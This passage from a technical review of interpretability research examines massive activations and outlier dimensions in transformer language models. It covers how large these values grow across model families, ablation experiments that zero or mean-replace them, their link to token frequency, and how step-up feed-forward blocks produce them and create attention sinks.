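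The plateau across the middle layers isn't universal. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models, the largest value keeps rising with depth. Falcon-2-11B climbs in several steps, and Gemma-7B has a spike in its last layer. The spike tokens also vary, and they aren't always words with little meaning. In Falcon-7B and two of the Gemma 3 models, they include ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". Across the models, massive activations are few and occupy a few fixed channels, which matches the 2024 description.

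Gemma 3's largest activations exceed the range of the 16-bit format float16, whose maximum is just above 65,500. Anything larger becomes infinity, so Owen and colleagues had to run the model in 32-bit precision.

### How large the values get

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, measured the size of the largest value rather than only checking whether it passes a threshold. They ran 24 checkpoints from eight model families, plus three instruction-tuned versions, on the same 5,000 text samples, totalling about 19.5 million tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. They recorded the embeddings, hidden states and outputs inside the blocks. In 22 of the 24 main checkpoints, the largest value was in the residual stream.

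A single unusual sample could determine the maximum, so the scan was repeated on random subsets for four of the models. With 1,000 samples, the maximum varied by at most about 10% between repeats, much less than the differences between models. The table shows the peak at one representative layer, which can be lower than the model's overall maximum.

| Family | Largest magnitude, by model size |
|---|---|
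| Qwen2.5 | 7,968 (1.5B); 13,248 (7B); 22,144 (32B) |
| Qwen3 | 14,208 (1.7B); 17,664 (8B); 35,328 (32B); 1,512 (30B, mixture of experts) |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 (0.8B); 956 (9B); 167 (27B); 132 (35B, mixture of experts) |
| Gemma 2 | 2,992 (2B); 1,656 (9B); 157,696 (27B) |
| Gemma 3 | 245,760 (4B); 696,320 (27B) |
| gpt-oss | 43,008 (20B) |

The peaks range from 122 to almost 700,000. They grow with model size in Qwen2.5 and in the ordinary Qwen3 models, but not in Qwen3.5 or Gemma 2. Three of the Gemma models in the table, including one Gemma 2 model, have peaks beyond the range of float16.

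A mixture-of-experts model splits each feed-forward block into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Chen and colleagues report peaks 14 to 23 times lower in such models than in ordinary models of similar size. The 23-fold difference matches the one between the two Qwen3 models with about 30 billion parameters. But gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its peak is 43,008.

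Training length has a clearer effect, though it could be tracked in only one model family. Ling-mini's peak activation rises from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 9,024 after 10 trillion, 9,600 after 15 trillion and 10,240 after 20 trillion.

Chen and colleagues count 20 of the 24 checkpoints as meeting the 2024 definition of massive activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails despite a peak of 7,968 because the median magnitude at that token is 13.9, which gives a ratio of about 570 rather than the required 1,000. The other three failures are Qwen3.5 models, whose values are small overall. Two models pass even though their printed figures also fall short of that ratio: Gemma-2-2B (2,992 against a median of 50.5) and Qwen3.5-27B (167 against 0.225). They presumably pass because of another token in the same layer. Unlike the peak values, the count of 20 therefore depends on details of the definition.

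### Spikes before full attention

Most of the models in these surveys use full attention, the kind described at the start. Some newer models replace it in most layers with linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed such hybrids in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, using 52 research checkpoints with 24 layers each. The checkpoints cover five kinds of linear attention, two sizes (340 million and 1.3 billion parameters) and different numbers of full attention layers. They compared the hybrids with pure linear and pure full attention models.

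In hybrid models, the token with the largest value often changes from layer to layer, so a plot of the maximum can jump between tokens. Su and colleagues therefore picked the token that received the most attention on average, the attention sink, and followed its largest value through the layers. They did this for 500 inputs, 100 each from general prose, scientific papers, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

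In models with two full attention layers, the sink's largest value within each preceding stretch of linear layers came immediately before full attention in 99.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 9% expected by chance. Other tokens also peaked there in 41% to 94% of cases. The sink differed more in the height of its peak, which was 1.9 to 28 times the highest earlier value in the stretch, compared with at most about 1.5 times for other tokens.

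Su and colleagues measured how much of the extreme value remains between two full attention layers, as a percentage of the lower of the two neighbouring spikes. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the average was 7% to 27% with two full attention layers, 27% to 60% with four and 78% to 93% with eight. As full attention layers become more frequent, the separate spikes merge into something like the long plateau in LLaMA2.

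A ratio can rise because the neighbouring spikes shrink, so they also report absolute heights. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models based on Gated DeltaNet, one of the five kinds of linear attention, the average height between spikes was 33 with two full attention layers, 34 with four and 304 with eight.

Su and colleagues found related patterns in 12 public checkpoints with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. In every checkpoint, the sink had higher values between spikes than two comparison tokens did. The spikes were less uniform, and in Nemotron-H-47B the sink's peak stood out slightly less than that of one comparison token.

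The 2026 surveys use "massive activation" in different senses. In the Qwen3.5 models, Su and colleagues report average heights of only 14 to 24 between spikes, well below the 2024 threshold of 100. They identify the phenomenon mainly by its shape across layers, whereas Chen and colleagues apply the threshold and exclude three of their four Qwen3.5 checkpoints.

### A profile by depth

These surveys mostly report the largest values. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* instead gives summary statistics for each layer of BERT-base, an older model with 768 channels that reads text in both directions. The paper uses a version fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Energy here means the sum of squared activations, and the top 1% of channels is about eight of the 768.

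| Layer | Mean channel variance | Kurtosis | Energy in the top 1% of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.25 | 9 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 14 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 41 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 73 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 135 | 49% |
| 11 | 0.58 | 271 | 55% |
| Pooler (final stage) | 0.54 | 73 | 53% |

Variance roughly doubles from the embeddings to layer 11, while kurtosis grows thirtyfold. At the final stage, kurtosis drops by almost three quarters but the energy share hardly changes. This can happen when energy that was concentrated in one channel spreads across several.

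The profile comes from 64 validation samples, one task and one training run, and the paper warns against extending it to large language models. The paper attributes the growth to values accumulating in the residual stream but doesn't test this. Unlike LLaMA2, BERT normalizes the hidden state after each residual addition, so its layers aren't a good guide to how values build up in LLaMA2.

### Function, cause and closed models

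A value's effect on the model can't be predicted from its location and size. LLaMA2-7B and Falcon-2-11B both have massive activations, but when Owen and colleagues set them to zero, LLaMA2-7B stopped working and Falcon-2-11B became only slightly worse.

Surveys are also weak evidence about causes, because model families differ in many ways at once. The peak is about 200 times lower in Qwen3.5-27B than in Qwen3-32B, but the newer family has linear attention in three quarters of its layers and additional gates on the output of the other layers. The Gemma 3 checkpoints are instruction-tuned, while the Gemma 2 ones are not. Chen and colleagues therefore make no causal claim. To link the spikes in hybrid models to full attention, Su and colleagues had to train new models with the full attention layer at different depths. The spike moved with the layer.

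All of these measurements require access to a model's internal values, so they cover only models with published weights. Extrapolating to closed models would be risky, even from open models by the same developer. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 come from the same company, but the peaks of one can hardly be predicted from the peaks of the other.

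## Removing extreme values from trained models

To test whether a model needs its extreme values, researchers overwrite them while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions become, a method called ablation. As a control, they usually overwrite the same number of randomly chosen values. The replacement is often zero and sometimes the value's own average over many texts. Setting massive activations to zero severely damages the model's predictions, but replacing them with their averages has little effect.

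### Outlier dimensions in BERT

Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, whose output for channel $j$ is

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\hat{x}_j + \beta_j$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the normalized value, $\gamma_j$ a learned scale and $\beta_j$ a learned constant. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for channels in which both $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ were at least three standard deviations from the layer's average, in at least half of the layers. (They relaxed these thresholds for two of the models.) BERT-base has two such channels, 308 and 381. The criterion concerns parameters rather than activations, but up to 95% of tokens also had unusually large values in the channels it selected.

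Setting $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ to zero in every layer makes the channel zero for every token. Doing this for both channels of BERT-base changes 48 parameters out of 110 million. The table gives the loss on masked words, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct word. The last column is an average over 1,000 random choices of channels.

| Model | Channels disabled | Loss, intact model | Loss, outliers disabled | Loss, random channels disabled |
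|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

In RoBERTa, the typical probability of the correct word falls from about 14% to 0.04%.

Disabling parameters does the most damage when it removes the same channels in layer after layer, so parameter size alone doesn't explain the effect. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest scales in BERT-base wherever they occurred, together with the matching constants, the loss rose only to 2.74. Choosing the 24 largest constants instead raised it to 3.42, still well below the 4.53 from disabling the same channels across layers.

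Kovaleva and colleagues also tested BERT-base on eight language tasks. Disabling the two outlier channels after the model had learned a task lowered its score by 44 points on a sentence similarity test and by 28 on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Disabling random pairs of channels lowered scores by about one point at most. But when the two outlier channels were disabled before the model learned the task, no score fell by more than 2.9 points. The rest of the network can evidently learn to work without them.

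Zeroing $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ together removes both the information that varies between tokens and the channel's usual level. Zeroing only $\gamma_j$ would have removed the variation and left the channel at the constant $\beta_j$. The scores therefore can't show whether BERT depends on the information in the channel or just on its usual level.

### The link to word frequency

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the test over five training runs. Disabling channels 308 and 381 reduced MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random channels left it at 84.5%. Puccetti and colleagues then counted a channel as an outlier dimension only if disabling it had an unusually large effect on MNLI accuracy, so their outlier dimensions are important for MNLI by definition.

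Their explanation starts from the fact that a few tokens are extremely common in text and most are rare. In each layer of BERT-base, they correlated the size of a token's value in channels 308 and 381 with the token's frequency in the training data, and found much higher correlations than for random channels. In channel 381, the correlation is highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the channel also does the most damage. In channel 308, the correlation is highest in the early layers, but the damage to masked-word prediction is greatest near the end. Frequency therefore fits the role of channel 381 better than that of channel 308.

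Disabling the two channels also removed a common attention pattern, in which most tokens attend to separators and punctuation. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this loss may explain the drop in accuracy, but they leave testing this to future work.

To look for a cause, they trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence. The second's had one every 256 tokens, or about a tenth as many separators. The third's had a separator after every sentence, but random rare tokens replaced many of the frequent ones.

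| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging channel |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Far fewer separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many frequent tokens replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The bottom row supports the frequency account, since a flatter distribution of tokens nearly eliminated the effect. But this model was also the worst to begin with, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may have less performance to lose. The middle row is harder to reconcile with the frequency account. Taking out most of the separators, which are very frequent tokens, made it *more* damaging to remove the one remaining outlier dimension. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with one such dimension relies on it more than a model with two. Each condition had only one training run, so the differences could also be due to chance.

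They also found outlier dimensions in a Vision Transformer. Disabling two of them lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image classification test from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found none in a protein model or an audio model, which they attribute to those models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens. But image patches don't come from a vocabulary, so skewed word frequencies can't be the only cause of outlier dimensions.

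### Task information in a single channel

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, did roughly the reverse of ablation by keeping only one channel. They fine-tuned eight models on five yes/no tasks and picked the channel that varied most across sentences. They then classified each sentence only by whether its value in that channel was above a threshold they chose using training examples.

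In GPT-2, this rule averaged 79.7% accuracy over the five tasks, compared with 81.9% for the whole model. In Pythia-410M, it matched the whole model's 91.4% on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. BERT's average accuracy fell from 83.6% to 69.4%, but its channel with the fifth-largest variance came within 0.6% of the whole model on QNLI.

Rudman and colleagues define an outlier dimension as a channel with at least five times the average variance, so a channel with large but steady values doesn't qualify. The definition also favours channels that carry the answer, because training on a yes/no task pushes the two groups of sentences apart and raises the variance of any channel that separates them. But in GPT-2, the three strongest outlier dimensions were the same before and after this training, so in that model at least, the task information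 ended up in channels that were already outliers. The threshold rule shows that the channel contains the information, but not that the model's own classifier depends on it.

### How outlier dimensions favour frequent words

The most detailed account of what outlier dimensions do concerns the last layer, whose output the model turns into a prediction. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) had eight models predict the next token after each of 50,000 100-word Wikipedia passages. They counted a channel as an outlier dimension if its median magnitude over the passages was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. Most of these channels were not outliers in earlier layers.

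They then set either the outlier dimensions or all the other dimensions to zero. The table also gives the number of different tokens each model predicted over all the passages.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, without them | Accuracy, only them | Different tokens, intact | Different tokens, without them | Different tokens, only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
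| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

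Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%, and keeping only random channels gave an accuracy below 0.1%. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions narrow the range of predictions. When only these dimensions were kept, OLMo-2 predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages. This is not a bad guess, since "the" and "a" together make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

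The mechanism follows from how a model computes its predictions. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has a row of weights $U_v$, and the model scores the token by multiplying this row with the last hidden state $h$. The score, called a logit, splits into a part from the set $O$ of outlier dimensions and a part from all the other channels:

$$\ell_v = \sum_{j \in O} U_{vj}\,h_j + \sum_{j \notin O} U_{vj}\,h_j$$

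In many outlier dimensions, the weights $U_{vj}$ correlate with how common token $v$ is, so a large $h_j$ raises the logits of common tokens together. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the logits of the tokens they boost, roughly as much as the other 5,084 channels combined. Since the softmax exponentiates the logits, an advantage of 5 multiplies a token's odds relative to another token by about 150.

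To find out how the model still predicts rare words, Macocco and colleagues tested whether the outlier dimensions lower the logit of "the" in contexts where it doesn't fit, or always raise it, so that the other channels have to outweigh them. They took tokens that the model predicts equally often with and without its outlier dimensions, such as "States". At the places where the model predicted these tokens, they split the logits into the contributions of the outlier dimensions and of the other channels. The outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", but the model predicted "States" because the other channels raised its logit by even more.

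Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outlier dimensions add 5 to the score of "the" and 1 to the score of "States", while the other channels add 6 and 14. The model predicts "States", by 15 to 11, and would still predict it without the outlier dimensions, by 14 to 6. Now suppose the other channels add 6 to "the" and 8 to a rarer word, to which the outlier dimensions add nothing. The model predicts "the", by 11 to 8, but zeroing the outlier dimensions makes it predict the rarer word, by 8 to 6. This is why models predict a wider variety of tokens without these dimensions. In Pythia-12B, the rank correlation between how common a token is and how often the model predicts it fell from 0.70 to 0.53 when they were removed.

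Zeroing the outlier dimensions is a cleaner test here than in BERT because no layers follow, so it only subtracts their contribution from each logit. Macocco and colleagues describe these dimensions as acting like a constant term, though the values of some correlate with the frequency of the predicted token. Replacing each dimension's value with its mean would show how much that variation contributes.

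Three of the eight models don't fit the pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancel out, and removing these dimensions lowers accuracy by less than half a point. Removing them from StableLM-2-12B lowers accuracy by 19 points, but the model then predicts *fewer* different tokens.

The result also conflicts with the finding that BERT predicts frequent words more often after losing its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and in the criteria for choosing channels may explain the conflict. Another possible reason is that Puccetti and colleagues usually disabled the channels in every layer, so the damage could spread through the rest of the network.

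Checkpoints from the training of Pythia-12B suggest that the model first learned to favor frequent words by other means, and that outlier dimensions later took over this function. After 500 steps, the model already over-predicted words such as "the" and "and", but it had only one outlier dimension, and removing it made no difference to accuracy. By step 4,000, it had 38 outlier dimensions, and removing them lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. By step 64,000, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 5.4 points.

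### Zero or the mean

Sun and colleagues compared the two replacement values for massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They overwrote the massive activations once, in the layer where these first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They computed the means from 100 RedPajama sequences and tested the models on other text. Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score about 40%.

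| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity on WikiText | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on WikiText | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting at most four extreme values to zero destroyed the 7B model's performance, while setting the same number of median-sized values to zero had no effect.

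To see what the two interventions show together, write the activation for a text $x$ as its mean plus a deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for the outputs of attention heads:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Setting $a(x)$ to zero removes both the constant $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, the part that differs between texts. Setting it to $\mu$ removes only $\delta(x)$. The model fails in the first case and works normally in the second, so it needs $\mu$ and makes practically no use of $\delta(x)$. Because $\mu$ is the same for every text, it gives later layers no information about the text. Sun and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to the bias $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, except that the model stores this constant in a token's hidden state rather than in its parameters.

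The deviations were already small, at about 6% of the mean for the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B and about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. By contrast, an activation of median size in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than its mean of 0.2.

Part of this constancy is trivial if every text starts with the same marker, because the first token attends only to itself and its hidden state therefore can't depend on the text that follows. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) leaves the first position unchanged for this reason. But Sun and colleagues omitted the marker by default, so the first token differed between texts, yet its massive activations hardly changed.

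The position of a massive activation can also carry a little information. In LLaMA2-7B, some massive activations appear at the first period or newline, wherever it occurs. Replacing their values with the mean values doesn't change their positions, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses this information.

*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) extends the idea from single values to the whole hidden state of a spike token, which it describes as converging to a fixed vector. Its method cuts off the spikes and adds back their effect from precomputed templates, which would be difficult if the effect depended much on the text.

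### What zeroing can't show

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model, even though it may seem like the natural way to represent a missing value. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), an unusual zero can act as a strong signal to later parts of the network. A model may therefore fail after values are set to zero because this puts it in a state that did not occur in training, not because it lost something useful.

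This objection is especially strong for massive activations. Zero is 18 standard deviations from the usual value of the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, and almost 90 in LLaMA2-13B. For the median-sized values in the control, zero is less than one standard deviation away. The control therefore shows that a model tolerates small changes to a few values, but it doesn't test a change as large as setting massive activations to zero.

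Zeroing the massive activations also makes the token's other values larger after normalization. RMSNorm divides the other values of LLaMA2-7B's first token by about 46 when the two massive activations are present. Without them, the divisor is much smaller, so later layers receive values many times larger than the near-zero ones they received from this token throughout training.

Mean replacement avoids most of this. It keeps activations closer to their usual distribution and deletes only the information that varies, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). For massive activations, the mean is so close to every actual value that the replacement barely changes the model's state. The unchanged scores also show that overwriting these values isn't harmful in itself.

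However, mean replacement can't show what the constant does, because it leaves the constant in place. The collapse after zeroing is the only evidence from these two experiments that the model depends on it. The constant might do something useful, or later layers might merely have adapted to its presence, much as BERT could learn its tasks without two channels if it lost them early enough. Experiments that train models without massive activations address this question more directly. Not all trained models depend on the constant, since Owen and colleagues found that Falcon-2-11B tolerates zeroing well.

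Replacing activations with their means can do more damage than setting them to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly more damage in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that units in such networks are often at zero anyway, but may rarely take their mean value.

### Clamping whole channels

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) ran a broader test on GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B. In each model, Li clamped the three channels with the largest massive activations, at every layer and every token, either to zero or to their median in that layer. If only one token in a sequence has a massive activation, the channel's median is an ordinary value, so clamping to the median removes the massive activation, as clamping to zero does. The median clamp is therefore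 not a substitute for Sun and colleagues' replacement with the mean.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention to the first token before | Attention to the first token after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.4 | 9.2 | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 0.675 | 0.049 |

Clamping three random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B, the attention sink at the first token practically disappeared, while tokens' attention to themselves and to the token before them hardly changed. GPT-2 and Pythia still broke down even though the sink remained, so losing the sink can't explain the damage there.

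With clamping, Llama-3-8B has a loss of 14.1, which is worse than the loss of about 11.8 it would get by giving all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. The clamped model's predictions are thus confidently wrong, as one might expect from a model in an unfamiliar state.

Clamping a channel at every token removes more than the massive activations. In GPT-2, an outlier dimension and a massive activation can share a channel, so the test may remove both. Li acknowledges that clamping is a stronger intervention than replacing single values and that the test used only eight sequences. Effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact figures could change with more text.

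### Resistance to adversarial changes

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations protect a model from small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Suppose a unit in a feed-forward block switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs rises above zero. If one input is 1,000 and its weight is 0.1, it adds 100 to the sum, and small changes to the other inputs can't switch the unit off. A large enough value keeps many units away from their switching points, so the network responds more simply to small changes.

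To test this, they zeroed the largest activations in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, in Pythia-160M and in a Vision Transformer. They then attacked the models and counted how many predictions stayed the same, whether or not they had been correct. They also counted the switching points near each input. The results for the two language models were:

| Model | Values set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack | Switching points nearby |
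|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| Small GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The changes are in the predicted direction and much larger than in the controls. The evidence is stronger for the small GPT because Pythia-160M kept few of its predictions under attack even when intact. The mathematical argument covers fully connected networks with residual connections, but not attention or normalization. Normalization limits how far a large value can move a block's input from the switching points, but it also shrinks the effect of changes in the other channels.

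Zeroing also cut accuracy by about half or more, and a damaged model may change its predictions more easily just because it assigns them lower probability. Mean replacement would help separate the two explanations. If the constant presence of a large value protects the model, mean replacement should preserve both accuracy and resistance to attack.

The large values in this study also differ from those in LLaMA2. Fahradyan and colleagues found theirs on every token in both language models, so they look more like outlier dimensions than like massive activations in the 2024 sense. The LLaMA2 results don't establish whether these values are also constants that carry no information about the text.

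## Tracing massive activations through the weights

Overwriting massive activations shows that a model depends on them, but not how they arise. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues looked for the origin in the weights, by following tokens through LLaMA2-7B and other models. (This 2026 paper comes from a different group than the 2024 paper that named massive activations.)

Researchers traced massive activations through the weights to explain why they appear only in the middle layers and in a few channels and tokens, why the affected channels spike together, and why the ratios between those channels' values hardly vary.

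### How the first token reaches the trigger

LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and these blocks are numbered 1 to 64. The massive activations that appear in layer 2 come from its feed-forward block, block 4, which Sun and colleagues call a step-up block.

Since the first token attends only to itself, with a weight of 1, each head simply passes on the token's own value vector. With $\tilde h_1$ for the normalized hidden state of the first token, the attention block reduces to

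$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = W_{VO}^{\top}\,\tilde h_1, \qquad W_{VO} = \sum_i W_V^{(i)} W_O^{(i)}$$

where the sum runs over the heads. Queries and keys drop out, and the matrix is the same for every prompt. According to Sun and colleagues, this fixed linear map turns the first token's hidden state toward one particular direction $s_\star$, the trigger direction.

To test how much the token's identity matters, they put each vocabulary token in first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 became spike tokens. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, the share ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, while the same tokens rarely spiked at later positions. The tokens that did not spike in first position were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues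 (2026) also trace the sink at the first position to an early two-block subnetwork that needs no semantic content.

Periods and newlines can reach the trigger direction from later positions. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned scales of RMSNorm, which makes their normalized vectors unusually long. In several early heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, which puts it in nearly the same situation as a first token. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) finds that initial and later tokens take different pathways to their large values. Both findings can hold if the pathways differ before the step-up block and converge there.

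### The quadratic amplifier

A Llama feed-forward block has two matrices that widen the hidden state, the gate projection and the up projection. It multiplies their outputs entry by entry before the down-projection:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\operatorname{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\right), \qquad \operatorname{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

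SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (5 becomes 4.97) and brings large negative ones close to zero (−5 becomes −0.03). Sun and colleagues found that SiLU barely changes the direction or length of the gate vector for spike tokens in the step-up block of LLaMA2-7B, so they replace $\operatorname{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$.

Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of the gate and up projections, and $D_{ki}$ the down-projection's weight from unit $i$ to channel $k$. Each unit now multiplies two linear functions of the same input, and channel $k$ of the output is

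$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i^{\top}\tilde h)(u_i^{\top}\tilde h) = \tilde h^{\top} U_k\,\tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, g_i u_i^{\top}$$

Replacing $U_k$ with its symmetric part $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^{\top})$ doesn't change the result, and a symmetric matrix splits into eigenvectors at right angles to each other. In the spike channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so only its eigenvector matters:

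$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s_\star^{\top}\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the trigger direction, and $d$ appears because RMSNorm gives every input a length of $\sqrt d$. (The paper prints $\sqrt d\cos\theta$ in the last step, apparently a misprint.) If $d = 4{,}096$ and the eigenvalue is 0.5, an invented value, an input along the trigger direction gives an output of 2,048, and one with a cosine of 0.5 gives 512. For an input in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/4{,}096$, so the average output is 0.5. Changing only the input's direction can therefore raise the output several thousandfold.

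The weights also show why the spike channels share one trigger direction. In these channels, a few entries $D_{ki}$ are abnormally large, and the corresponding rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel. Suppose that a single unit $i$ dominates and that $u_i = c\,g_i$. Then

$$S_k \approx c\,D_{ki}\, g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad s_\star = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}, \qquad \lambda_k = c\,\|g_i\|^2 D_{ki}$$

Only $D_{ki}$ depends on the channel, so every spike channel responds to the same direction. The ratio between the values in spike channels $k$ and $l$ is $D_{ki}/D_{li}$, regardless of how closely the token aligns with that direction.

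The 2024 census provides a rough check. If both spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B have the same ratio between the two spike channels, the product of the largest and smallest of the four massive activations must equal the product of the middle two. The products are nearly equal, at 1.25 million (2,622 × 477) and 1.24 million (1,547 × 802).

### From the spike to the attention sink

The massive activations persist after block 4 because the values that the following blocks add to the spike channels are two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Block 62 then adds values about as large as the massive activations but with the opposite sign, which makes it a step-down block. In LLaMA2-7B, matrices $U_k$ with exceptionally large entries occur only in the step-up and step-down blocks. Wang et al. likewise attribute the sudden late decay to negative eigenvalues. Attention blocks can also cancel spikes. In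 Qwen3-14B, the only step-down block is an attention block, the 79th of 80 blocks.

In between, every block receives the spike token through RMSNorm. No entry of a vector can exceed the vector's length, so

$$|\tilde h_j| = \sqrt d\,\frac{|h_j|}{\|h\|} \le \sqrt d$$

The limit is 64 for LLaMA2-7B. With the divisor of about 46 mentioned earlier, the largest massive activation enters the next block as about 56, and an ordinary value of 0.2 enters as 0.004. The normalized vector is therefore sparse, with a few large entries and the rest near zero. It is also nearly the same for every spike token, because the ratios between the spike channels are fixed and normalization cancels the overall size. Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states of spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B vary before the step-up block but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it. This vector supplies the constant that mean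 replacement leaves intact.

A sparse, constant input produces a constant key. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of spike channels and $w_j$ is row $j$ of a head's key matrix, the spike token's key is

$$k_s \approx \sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}} \tilde h_j\, w_j$$

Sun and colleagues report that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens align better with the spike token's key than with ordinary keys, so the spike token scores higher regardless of the text. If its score before the softmax were 8 higher than that of each of 1,000 other tokens, it would receive 75% of the attention. In other heads, the queries align better with ordinary keys, and no attention sink forms.

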